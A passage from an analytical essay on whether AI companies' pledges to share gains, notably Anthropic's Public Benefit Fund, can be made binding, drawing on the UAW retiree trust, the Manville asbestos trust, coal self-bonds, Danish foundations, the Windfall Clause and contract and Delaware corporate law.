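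The rule stops managers from using the company's own shares to keep themselves in power. In *Speiser v. Baker*, Allen (1987) considered such a scheme at Health-Chem, a listed company. Another company, Health Med, held 42% of Health-Chem's stock. Health-Chem had 95% of the economic interest in Health Med, but only about 9% of its votes. Two businessmen, Marvin Speiser and Leon Baker, held the other votes in Health Med, so they could control Health-Chem while owning less than 35% of its equity.

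Speiser argued that section 160(c) didn't apply, because Health-Chem lacked a majority of the votes in Health Med. Allen agreed that the clause literally meant this, but he concluded that the shares could still "belong" to Health-Chem and refused to dismiss the case. If the 42% block couldn't vote, the public's share of the vote would rise from 40% to about two thirds.

The rule matters less at Anthropic for now, because the Fund's Class N stock can vote only where the law requires it, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The rule would stop Anthropic from casting even those votes. Delaware makes an exception for shares that a company holds as a fiduciary, and H2O's law casebook gives the example of stock in an employee retirement plan. The casebook also says the law treats a parent's stock held by a wholly owned subsidiary as treasury stock, like shares the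 company has bought back. While Anthropic owns the Fund, dividends on the stock would only move cash from one part of Anthropic to another, so the Fund can't raise outside money that way.

If the parent goes bankrupt, its ownership of the subsidiary passes to the bankruptcy estate along with its other property. In 2003 a Colorado court let a bankruptcy trustee take control of a single-owner LLC and sell the LLC's land to pay the owner's creditors.

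However, the subsidiary's own creditors are paid before the parent's. Suppose the subsidiary has $10 billion in cash and has signed contracts to pay $2 billion in grants. The grant recipients have a claim on the subsidiary, so they should receive their $2 billion before the parent's creditors get the remaining $8 billion. Courts can override this order if the grants were gifts by an insolvent company, and in rare cases they can merge the two estates. Still, a signed grant agreement with the Fund would protect a charity much better than an announcement by Anthropic.

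### The UAW Retiree Medical Benefits Trust

The largest American attempt to put a company's promise beyond its reach began in 2007, when GM negotiated with the UAW, the carworkers' union. The union accepted a trust, called a VEBA, that would take over responsibility for retirees' health care at GM, Ford and Chrysler.

#### Why the carmakers paid

GM spent $5.4 billion on health care in 2005, more than two thirds of it on retirees. Leighty (2014), in *What's Next for VEBAs?*, puts the retirees' cost at $1,045 for each vehicle GM made. Japanese carmakers spent $450 per vehicle on workers and retirees together. By the 2007 deal, GM's obligation to its retirees was $51 billion, while its stock market value was $21 billion.

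Paying into a trust would replace this open-ended debt with a fixed one. *What Do the New Auto Industry VEBAs Mean*, a brief from AARP, an organisation for older Americans, noted that the retirees' benefits had been uncapped and that the new arrangement might put them at risk. If medical prices rose faster than expected, the trust would have to find more money or cut benefits.

The union had reasons to accept that risk. GM was threatening to impose cuts whether or not the union agreed, and the UAW couldn't be sure a court would stop it. GM's credit rating had fallen to junk, and no agency insures health benefits. The Truth About Cars' *General Motors Death Watch 165* (2008) quotes Cal Rapson, a UAW vice president, as saying that money "paid up front" would protect retirees if GM's finances changed.

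The two sides agreed that GM's part of the trust should be fully funded, then chose assumptions that made this cheaper. They assumed medical costs would rise 5% a year, which reduced the obligation from $51 billion to $47 billion. They also assumed the trust would earn 9% a year, although GM used 6% for its own accounts. To cover a dollar due in twenty years, the trust would need to invest 31 cents today at 6%, but only 18 cents at 9%. The higher rate reduced the obligation further, to $38 billion. GM was to provide about $30 billion of this, and workers about $8 billion through pay rises they gave up. GM also promised up to 20 yearly payments of $165 million if the trust ran low.

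Across the three companies, the trust was to receive $56.5 billion in place of obligations that the companies had valued at $88.7 billion.

#### What the bankruptcies changed

The trust was due to start paying for care in January 2010. Chrysler went bankrupt in April 2009, still owing it $10.6 billion, and GM went bankrupt in June, owing it about $20 billion. A court had approved the settlement, but the debts were unsecured. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company in bankruptcy can reduce what it has pledged to a VEBA, but its creditors can't take what the VEBA already has.

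GM and Chrysler replaced about half of what they owed with stock in the reorganised companies. Ford avoided bankruptcy but also negotiated new terms. The trust took over cash and investments from the carmakers' older health funds, more than $10 billion of it from GM, and received the following:

| Company | Notes, at face value | Shares and rights to buy shares |
|---|---|---|
| GM | $2.5 billion | 17.5% of the common stock, $6.5 billion of preferred stock, and warrants for another 2.5% |
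| Chrysler | $4.6 billion | 55% of the company |
| Ford | $13.2 billion | Warrants for 362 million shares |

Critics objected that the union's retirees had done better than creditors of the same or higher rank. Chrysler's secured lenders were owed $6.9 billion and got $2 billion, or 29 cents on the dollar, while the trust, which ranked below them, got a large note and most of the new company. GM's bondholders, who were owed about $27 billion, received 10% of the new GM and some warrants. In each case a new company, backed by the US government, bought the good assets and chose which old debts to take on. Both new companies needed UAW members to build their cars, so they had a reason to treat the union's retirees well. People displaced from other industries couldn't expect the same from an AI company's rescuers, who wouldn't need their labor.

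The GM and Chrysler retirees also lost dental and eye care in 2009, though the trust later restored both.

#### How the trust has fared

Eleven trustees run the trust. Six are independent and the UAW appoints the other five, while the carmakers have no say. The trust keeps each company's money in a separate account, so Ford's retirees don't pay for a shortfall at Chrysler.

The trustees sold the carmakers' stock over several years. They raised about $1.8 billion from the Ford warrants in March 2010 and sold part of the GM holding at $33 a share that November. Fiat bought the trust's remaining 41.5% stake in Chrysler in 2014 for $4.35 billion. Under its deal with the US government, the trust could keep proceeds from Chrysler only up to $4.25 billion plus 9% a year, so retirees would not have received any gains above that limit.

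The trust was alarmingly underfunded in its early years. At the end of 2011 it had $52.4 billion to meet obligations of $85.3 billion, or 61 cents per dollar. A news report reposted around that time by PNHP, a doctors' group, blamed the shortfall on medical costs, poor investment returns and the trust's dependence on company stock. The union responded by seeking to divert 10% of active workers' profit-sharing into the trust.

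The trust was 93% funded at the end of 2013 and 74% funded a year later, according to Gardner Web's *UAW Healthcare Trusts Report $20.7 Billion Funding Shortfall*. The drop came mostly from accounting changes and higher estimates of members' life expectancy. The trustees had to plan for more years of care, though no money had gone missing.

The trust has lasted better than its early figures suggested. Lucidodata's *UAW Retiree Medical Benefits Trust* lists $62.9 billion in assets for the 2024 filing year, more than in 2011, even though the trust was spending $3 billion to $4 billion a year on care. The trust had 503,874 members in March 2026 (UAW Trust, 2026), so those assets come to roughly $125,000 per member. In June 2025 it added a benefit that reimburses some medical expenses.

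The trust was also lucky, because it began investing near the bottom of a financial crisis and share prices then had one of their longest rises on record. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service expected that the money would probably run out before the trust's planned 80 years were over, and that could still happen. But the factory workers' trust is still paying, long after GM ended health cover for its older salaried retirees.

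### Caterpillar's VEBA

Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, shows how little a VEBA is worth without enough money. The company capped its contributions to retirees' health care, and in a 1998 contract with the UAW it agreed to a VEBA that would cover costs above the cap. Caterpillar put in roughly $32 million. Medical costs rose quickly, the fund was empty by late 2004, and the company began charging retirees for the costs above the cap.

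The fund had kept all its money safe from Caterpillar's creditors, who never tried to claim it. Its weakness was that nobody had to refill it. If costs above the limit started at $3 million a year and grew by 25% a year, $32 million would last just under six years without investment income. Doubling the fund to $64 million would add only about two and a half years.

While its money lasted, the VEBA also hid the cut from retirees by paying bills that would have given them a reason to sue. Some sued in 2006, claiming that Caterpillar had promised them free care for life. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that they were too late, because the six-year time limit had started with the 1998 contract. The VEBA had covered those bills for most of the six years.

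### The Manville trust

Johns-Manville, a large maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while its business was still healthy, because it expected enormous claims from people with lung disease. Its reorganisation plan freed the company from these claims by transferring them to a trust, which opened in late 1988 to pay them.

The trust got some cash and insurance money, bonds that Manville would pay off over many years, and a right to part of the company's future profits. It also got half of Manville's common stock, and preferred shares that could raise its stake to 80%. The trust was worth billions of dollars on paper, but most of that value depended on one building-materials company, and little of it could be spent right away.

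The planners had expected up to about 100,000 claims over the trust's life, but it had received more than that by 1990. It had settled over 20,000 of them at an average of about $42,000 and was nearly out of cash, so a federal judge stopped the payments. After several years of litigation, the trust began paying again in 1995 at 10% of each claim's value. It lowered the rate to 5% in 2001, raised it to 7.5% in 2008 and later returned it to about 5%. Someone with a claim worth $100,000 might have received the full amount in 1989, $10,000 in 1996 or $5,000 in 2002.

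These cuts were needed mainly because far more people were ill than anyone had planned for. A trust with the same assets in government bonds would also have run short. But holding Manville stock made the crisis of 1990 worse. The trust couldn't sell a controlling stake in a company just out of bankruptcy without accepting a very low price, so it couldn't use that wealth to pay the sick people who were waiting.

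The stock did become valuable later. The trust collected large dividends in the 1990s and received about $1.5 billion for its shares when Berkshire Hathaway bought the company in 2001. Without the stake, people who fell ill after 2001 would have received even less. A fund that holds its sponsor's stock therefore needs enough other money to pay early claimants, and a rule that stops them from using up what later claimants will need. The trust's percentage system is a reasonable rule, but it came too late to treat people equally.

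### Nuclear plants and coal mines

American regulators have faced a similar problem with companies that must clean up their sites. A nuclear plant may run for 60 years before its owner has to dismantle it, and a coal company has to restore the land after mining it. In both industries, the company has to pay for this work when the site has stopped earning money.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant owners to show that they will be able to pay for decommissioning. Most use an external trust, whose money they can spend only for that purpose. Owners report to the commission at least every two years on whether the fund is on track, and must make up any shortfall. Where state regulators don't set the plant's prices, federal rules forbid the trust to buy securities issued by the owner or other nuclear operators.

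These trusts have survived bankruptcies. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, went bankrupt in 2001 and again in 2019, and its creditors couldn't take the decommissioning money either time. The funds can still be too small. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the commission's formula often produced lower figures than plant-specific estimates. The system also depended on contributions that regulators let most utilities collect from their customers, a source of money that AI pledges lack.

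A 1977 federal law makes coal companies post a bond before they mine, so that the state can restore the land if they don't. The law lets states accept an easier option, a "self-bond", from a company that passes certain financial tests. A self-bond has no insurer and usually no collateral, so it is only the company's promise to pay.

Alpha Natural Resources, one of the country's largest coal producers, had $411 million in self-bonds in Wyoming. In May 2015 the state told the company it no longer met the tests and had 90 days to find other security. Alpha went bankrupt in August, before the deadline. Arch Coal followed in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April. Together, the three had more than $2 billion in self-bonds.

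A rule that requires security only when a company weakens is likely to fail, because by then insurers charge too much and banks won't lend. Wyoming settled for a priority claim of $61 million against Alpha's $411 million obligation, or about 15%. It accepted a similar fraction from Arch.

Taxpayers didn't have to pay for most of this clean-up. The large mines stayed open, and the reorganised companies or the mines' buyers replaced the self-bonds with bonds from outside insurers. Self-bonding had saved the industry money for decades, and the states avoided the worst, but they were lucky that the mines were still worth running. A state holding the self-bond of a company with no profitable mines left would have had very little to bargain with.

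Anthropic's Fund currently resembles a self-bond more than a decommissioning trust, because its value depends on the company's own prospects.

### Companies that foundations own

Denmark offers evidence on what happens when a foundation keeps a large stake in one business for decades. Foundations control several of its biggest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. A founder who gives shares to such a foundation can't take them back, and a public authority supervises the foundation.

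Steen Thomsen, of Copenhagen Business School, and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) and found that those owned by foundations performed at least as well as the others. Economists might expect them to do badly, because a foundation has no owners who grow richer if it pushes managers harder, and no bidder can buy the company without the foundation's consent. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three co-authors found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

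Workers seem to benefit too. Børsting and Thomsen reported in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017) that foundation-owned companies paid somewhat better and kept their staff longer. This fits Shleifer and Summers's theory, based on takeovers, that an owner that can't easily sell its stake finds it easier to keep unwritten promises.

None of this proves that foundation ownership causes good results. Founders rarely give a foundation a failing company, so the foundations may have started with better businesses. Low debt could also explain much of the difference in survival. The design of the foundation also matters. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) that companies did better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's. That is a reason for concern about OpenAI, where nearly the same people sat on both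 boards after the reorganisation.

The Danish results also come from foundations that control their companies. An independent charity with 5% of Anthropic would bear the risk of owning one stock without the power to replace the company's managers. In the United States, it might also not be allowed to keep the stock. Since 1969, tax law has generally limited a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock. Founders with large voting stakes could reach that limit before the foundation held any stock. A foundation that receives too much as a gift usually has five years to sell the excess.

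Even a successful foundation's wealth can swing widely. Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value in about a year after their peak in mid-2024, as rivals caught up in weight-loss drugs. The company's foundation could wait for a recovery because it mostly funds research, which it can postpone. A fund that supports people who have just lost their income is less able to wait.

### Keeping the stake or selling it

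ERISA limits employer stock and property to 10% of a pension plan's assets because a worker already depends on her employer for wages and shouldn't lose her savings too if the company fails. This argument is much weaker for people displaced by AI. A translator doesn't work for Anthropic, and stock in AI companies could act as insurance for her, paying most when AI does the most damage to her trade.

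A stake in one developer insures a worker only against that developer's success. The table uses invented numbers to compare how much a $70 billion fund could pay each displaced worker years later if it were invested in the sponsor's own shares, in a spread of AI companies, or in the whole stock market.

| What happens | Displaced workers | Sponsor's shares | Many AI companies | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
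| AI booms and the sponsor wins | 10 million | $42,000 | $21,000 | $14,000 |
| AI booms and a rival wins | 10 million | $1,400 | $21,000 | $14,000 |
| AI booms but competition wipes out developers' profits | 10 million | $2,100 | $3,500 | $17,500 |
| AI disappoints | 1 million | $21,000 | $35,000 | $105,000 |

The sponsor's shares rise sixfold in the first case and lose at least 70% in the others. A basket of AI companies' shares triples in value in the first two cases and halves in the last two. The whole market gains between 50% and 150%.

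Spreading the money across AI companies avoids the risk of backing the wrong one, and still pays more than the market if the industry does well. It fails in the third case, which people who favour AI stock tend to overlook, where many companies sell equally good models, prices fall, and most of the gains go to the businesses that use AI. Workers would still lose their jobs, but the developers' shares would do badly. A fund that owned the whole market would include the businesses that gained.

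One reason for a fund to keep some of the sponsor's stock is that the company may give shares more readily if the fund won't sell them at once. A company may be willing to give 5% of its shares when it would never give the same value in cash. A fund that sold everything on the first day would also miss the later growth that makes a pledge of shares attractive. But if the fund never sells, the recipients' money depends on how one company performs.

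Selling a fixed portion each year avoids having to guess the best time to sell. A tenth of the present holding of Anthropic's Fund is about 85 million shares, worth roughly $7.4 billion at the 23 November price. If the fund sold that many every year, after five years it would still hold half its original shares, which couldke rise in value, and the proceeds from the rest would be in other investments or already paid to recipients. Independent trustees would follow the schedule more reliably than Anthropic's managers, who might hesitate to sell when the price was low or when a sale could alarm investors, which may be when the fund most needs to be less dependent on Anthropic.

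## Who can sue, and for what? Contracts, charters and public enforcers

If Anthropic's board never releases any shares from the Public Benefit Fund, people who have lost work to AI can't sue. An independent trust protects only what a company has already handed over. Until then, a pledge depends on someone having both the right to demand the transfer and a reason to use that right.

### The Windfall Clause

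*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the fullest design for a binding pledge by AI companies. It proposes that firms promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them, and that they sign while such profits still look unlikely. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm done by the technology that produced it.

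The clause works much like a progressive income tax, but its thresholds grow with the world economy. In the paper's example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this band | What the firm owes on $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
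| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, because profits don't reach this band |

The firm owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

Alphabet, Google's parent, earned about $132 billion in 2025, more than any other technology company. World output that year was about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, so the first threshold was $117 billion. Alphabet would have owed 1% of the $15 billion above it, or roughly $150 million. If the contract instead adjusted world output for price differences between countries, the total would be over $200 trillion and Alphabet would owe nothing. A drafter therefore has to specify which measure applies.

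Anthropic would owe nothing on either measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so it would fall short of the threshold even if it had no costs. To owe as much in one year as its Fund now holds on paper, $74 billion, a company would need a profit of about $1.5 trillion. The clause is designed for a future in which one firm earns a noticeable share of the world's income, and it would do little for people who lose their jobs before then.

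#### Why directors may sign it

Directors of an ordinary company must act in its interests, so a shareholder might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that American courts usually defer to directors' judgement about donations, even when the benefit to the company is intangible. Courts also judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it.

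O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a small start-up, but the options were a reasonable award then because they would probably turn out to be worth far less.

They then estimate what the clause would cost a firm that had a 1% chance in 2019 of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. At a discount rate of about 10%, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. A rate of exactly 10% gives about $1.1 billion, which a large company could still defend.

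The argument gets weaker as the windfall gets closer. If the same profits were ten years away and 30% likely, the expected cost would be about $620 billion, which directors would find hard to describe as an ordinary donation. A company that waits until success looks likely may therefore lose the easiest legal justification for signing, although a public benefit corporation would have more freedom to do so.

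### Objections to the clause

#### Loopholes

A firm that owes $488 billion a year would gain by spending any smaller amount to escape the debt. The people who drafted the clause years earlier might have had a few million dollars for legal advice. Critics doubt that any contract could survive such a mismatch in resources.

A company can also easily shrink its profit on paper. In the 1980s the writer Art Buchwald was owed a share of the net profits from the film *Coming to America*. Paramount took in about $288 million from the film and reported no net profit. Buchwald and his producer won in court but received only $900,000 between them.

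Extra spending on lawyers brings diminishing returns, because a judge still has to read the same contract and evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the danger and think careful drafting and monitoring could remove some of it, but not the risk that a firm ignores its obligations. A pledge of shares avoids much of the accounting problem. If a charity holds ordinary stock, managers can't easily hide profits from it without hiding them from every other shareholder.

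#### Weak remedies

Suppose the firm refuses to pay the $488 billion it owes. Its lawyers think there is a 60% chance that a court will make it pay in full, and the case will cost $1 billion. The expected cost of refusing is then about $294 billion, which is $194 billion less than paying. To remove that incentive, a court would have to award more than $800 billion. An award so far above the debt would be a penalty, and courts don't generally enforce penalties for breach of contract.

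The recipients are worse off if the firm breaks the contract before the windfall arrives, perhaps by selling its most promising research to a company that hasn't signed. They would have to persuade a judge that the research was likely to earn trillions of dollars, and the judge might dismiss that as speculation and award very little. Courts are also reluctant to take property back from a buyer who acted honestly.

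Once the profits exist and a payment is overdue, the claim is much simpler because it is an ordinary debt. Drafters can also reduce the earlier risk by requiring regular disclosure, letting independent experts decide the loss from a breach, and promising shares, which a court may be more willing to order a company to deliver. A firm that breaks its promise may also face angry customers, staff and governments, but it is much less certain that this would deter it when $488 billion a year is at stake.

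#### Investors would rather back someone else

Investors should pay less for shares in an AI company that has signed the clause than for shares in an equally promising one that hasn't. In the example above, the clause takes about 10% of profits in the outcome that matters most to investors. The company that signed would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same money, and might fall behind a less generous rival. OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns partly because new investors wanted ordinary shares.

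One suggested remedy, exempting profits that belong to shares the company issues after signing, creates a large loophole. A start-up with 80 shares could sign, issue 320 more over the years, and so cut the clause's coverage to a fifth of its original level.

Anthropic's public offering suggests that investors will accept a modest pledge. They bought at $83 a share knowing about the 5% contribution. Nobody knows what they would have paid without the pledge, but it didn't prevent the sale. Requiring all the leading companies to sign would deal with the objection more fully.

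#### Why not tax the windfall?

A government can tax every company, including those that would never sign a voluntary clause, and voters can remove officials who spend the money badly. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall. They argue for the clause because it requires persuading only a few firms, while a tax needs a political majority, and because it could send money abroad. Sending money abroad matters because Congress is unlikely to pay, for example, a translator in Manila who loses work to an American model.

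US Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on data centres. On 1 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national fund that would receive half the shares in the big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Half of Anthropic would be worth nearly $800 billion at the 23 November price, more than ten times the Fund's holding. Anthropic's existing shareholders would probably argue in court that the government was taking their property without compensation.

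Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued for taxing his industry. In May 2025 he suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn from the use of their models. In a January 2026 essay he called for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. A 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would raise about $2 billion a year, while the Windfall Clause would raise nothing. Revenue is harder to hide than profit, but companies that are losing money would still owe a tax on it.

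A tax doesn't by itself give displaced workers anything, because Congress can spend the proceeds on something else. They would have a claim only if a law also set out who should be paid and how much, as the Coal Act did for retired miners. A tax and the clause can work together. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest reducing what a firm owes under the clause if its taxes and donations together become too heavy.

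### Why rivals might sign, and stay

Companies might sign a Windfall Clause without being pressed. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used a mathematical model to argue that companies could gain from signing, because it would make a dangerous race safer for all of them.

In the model, several firms compete to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Because safety slows a firm down, its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing, so they all want the winner to be careful, but each is tempted to cut safety to get ahead.

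The temptation depends on how much a firm minds losing, which the model represents as enmity, *e*. At 0, a rival's victory is as good as winning, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead when *e* is 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

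Now suppose that every firm has promised to donate a share *p* of the prize. Let *d* measure how much firms dislike where the donations go, on the same scale as *e*. The winner keeps less, so losing hurts less, and effective enmity falls to

e(1 − p) / (1 − pd)

The table continues the example with two firms and a *d* of 0.2, which means both firms quite like the causes. Winning safely without a clause would be worth 1.

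| | No clause | 50% pledged | 65% pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's safety | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Winner's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Loser's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Even the leader does better by promising most of the prize to others, because the promise makes the race much less likely to end in disaster. Bova and colleagues found that firms have more reason to agree to such a clause when there are more competitors or when losing is worse. Even after the firms learn who is ahead, there is usually still a clause that suits them all, so they would seldom want to leave during the race.

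The clause would take effect only if every competitor had joined, so that no firm could enjoy the added safety without signing. But this would give each competitor a veto, since nobody would owe anything if one American start-up or Chinese laboratory refused.

The model shows why a firm might stay in until the race is over, but not why the winner would then pay, since the danger has passed by that point. In the last column, a winner that kept its promise would get 0.87, and one that broke it would get 1. The machinist's employer had the same temptation once she had done her work. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

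The results also depend on strong assumptions: that disaster hurts all the firms equally, that a windfall is impossible without some risk of disaster, and that firms place some value on the causes they fund. If executives think the danger is small, as many do, the main benefit of signing disappears.

### What makes a promise enforceable

#### Something in return

Courts usually enforce a promise only if something is given in return. Lawyers call this consideration, and it can be modest. In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston pledged $5,000 to Allegheny College, payable after her death. She paid $1,000 early, then changed her mind. In 1927 New York's highest court made her estate pay the rest. Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge, reasoned that the college had taken on a duty to name a memorial fund after her when it accepted the first payment.

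A Massachusetts synagogue lost its case in 1989. A dying man had promised it $25,000 in front of witnesses, and it planned to use the money to turn a storage room into a library named after him. The court refused to enforce the promise because the congregation had given nothing in return and had done no more than include the money in its budget.

A charity that agrees to run a retraining programme in return for an AI company's pledge has a reasonable claim, particularly if it has already hired staff, but a displaced translator who reads about the pledge in a newspaper has none. A union could give something in return on its members' behalf, such as agreeing not to strike over the introduction of AI. The route is easier in Pennsylvania, where under a 1927 law a written promise can't fail for lack of consideration (something given in return) if the signer also states in writing an intention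 to be legally bound.

#### Who the contract is for

People who didn't sign a contract can sometimes enforce it if the parties meant to give them that right, but standing to benefit from the contract isn't enough.

California's Supreme Court drew this line in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), where the plaintiffs' position was close to that of people displaced by AI. The federal government had paid three companies to train and employ residents of a poor part of East Los Angeles. One of them, Socoma, promised 650 jobs but hired only 186 people and dismissed most of them early. Residents sued for the wages and training they had missed.

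The residents lost by four votes to three. The majority held that the government had made the contracts to improve the neighbourhood as a whole, and that the residents would have benefited only incidentally. The contracts also let the government recover money for jobs that the companies failed to create. The court took this as a sign that the companies hadn't agreed to face thousands of individual claims.

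A pledge "for the benefit of workers displaced by AI" would probably fail in the same way. The drafters could avoid this by defining who is eligible and stating that those people may sue. A company may reasonably fear many lawsuits, so it might prefer to give the right to sue to one representative.

Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, has a representative of this kind. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the deal created an independent board to protect its social mission and gave the board the right to sue Unilever at Unilever's expense. The board sued in 2022 to stop Unilever from selling Ben & Jerry's Israeli business. A judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled.

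*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) calls the arrangement a "spectacular failure" that harmed investors and set back the board's own cause. That is a fair warning about giving people a broad mission and the power to fight for it. An enforcer whose only job is to collect a fixed number of shares on fixed dates would have much less to dispute.

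#### Getting the shares themselves

A court that finds a breach of contract usually awards money. It can order the company to do what it promised (specific performance), but normally only if money would be inadequate.

The difference matters a lot for a pledge of shares. Suppose a company fails to deliver 10 million shares when the price is $83, and the recipient wins in court four years later, when the price has tripled to $249. If the judge values the shares on the day of the breach and adds simple interest at 5%, the recipient gets $996 million. The shares would by then be worth $2.49 billion, so the company saves about $1.5 billion by breaking its promise. Delaware courts sometimes use the highest price within a reasonable time after the breach, which narrows the gap.

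Judges are more willing to order the transfer of shares in a private company, because nobody can buy those on an exchange. Now that Anthropic's stock trades publicly, a recipient has a weaker argument that money would be an inadequate substitute for shares. The parties can make an order for delivery more likely by agreeing in the contract that a court should grant one. Elon Musk's 2022 agreement to buy Twitter had such a term. When he tried to withdraw, Twitter sued in Delaware to make him complete the deal, and he paid the full $44 billion shortly before the scheduled trial.

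Specific performance doesn't help people who have no contract. If an AI company promised shares to a charity, the charity could ask a court to order the company to hand them over, but displaced workers would have to rely on the charity to do so.

#### Damages agreed in advance

A contract can also fix the sum a party will owe for a breach, known as liquidated damages. The recipient then doesn't have to prove a loss that is hard to measure, such as the harm to laid-off workers when a grant arrives two years late. But the sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, and a court will refuse to enforce it if it looks like a punishment.

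A court would probably enforce a charge of 1% of the overdue shares for each month of delay, but probably not a clause that doubled the debt after a single missed day. The money goes to whoever the contract names, so a fund for displaced workers would collect it only if the contract gave the fund that right.

### What public benefit status adds

Ford Motor shows the problem that this kind of company was partly meant to solve. Two years after announcing the five-dollar day, Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends, saying he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. In 1919 Michigan's Supreme Court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million, ruling that a business exists mainly for its shareholders' profit.

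A public benefit corporation has more freedom, because its directors must balance profit against other interests, including those of people its conduct affects. Those people surely include a translator whose clients have switched to Claude. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, directors owe such people no duty. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it acknowledged that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that public benefit status alone doesn't make directors accountable to anyone else.

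Even stockholders need a minimum holding to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $87.64 a share, $2 million buys about 22,800 Anthropic shares. A thousand displaced workers could reach the $2 million threshold by investing $2,000 each, if they could afford it.

They would probably lose. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. A Delaware court applied this test in July 2026 in a case about MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that makes student loans. MPower was short of cash and accepted a rescue that raised two lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85% (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

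Stockholders of a public benefit corporation sued, claiming that a committee of directors hadn't looked hard enough for a better price. In an ordinary company facing a change of control, directors have to seek the best value reasonably available to stockholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have this duty, because they have other interests to weigh. The stockholders had accepted that the committee was independent and hadn't challenged how it balanced those interests, so the judge dismissed the case.

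This ruling should make it easier for Anthropic's directors to carry out a pledge. If they gave the Fund another 2% of the company, or rejected a bidder who planned to cancel it, a stockholder would find it hard to sue them. The ruling gives the same protection to directors who decide to give nothing.

Shareholders are also unlikely to enforce a gain-sharing pledge, because they benefit when the company breaks it. A pension fund that bought Anthropic stock purely as an investment would have little reason to sue for a faster transfer.

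By law, a public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on its goals, how it measures progress and how well it has done. It needn't publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that. The company could include a pledge to share AI gains among the goals it reports on, which would at least make neglecting the pledge harder to conceal.

#### Changing the charter

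A company can write a pledge into its charter, the document that sets out its purpose and classes of stock. A later board couldn't drop the pledge on its own. Under Delaware's general rule, the board has to propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the voting power have to approve it. The charter can require a larger majority, and holders of a class of stock usually get a separate vote on changes that would harm that class's rights.

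The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) chapter required approval by two thirds of the shares for certain amendments and mergers that would let a public benefit corporation give up its public purpose. Delaware repealed that rule in 2020, so an ordinary majority is now enough unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

Unless Anthropic's charter requires more, the founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, could alone provide the majority needed to remove a pledge. The board would have to propose the change first, so the Trust's power over directors matters. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that one of the Trust's four appointments needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told her that trustees who disagreed with the board might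 be unable to remove a majority of its members.

Others can also override the Trust. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Anthropic justified the original provisions by saying that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. That is sensible for a new way of running a company, but a pledge of a fixed number of shares needs much less correcting, so its drafters could require an independent recipient's consent to any change.

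### Attorneys general

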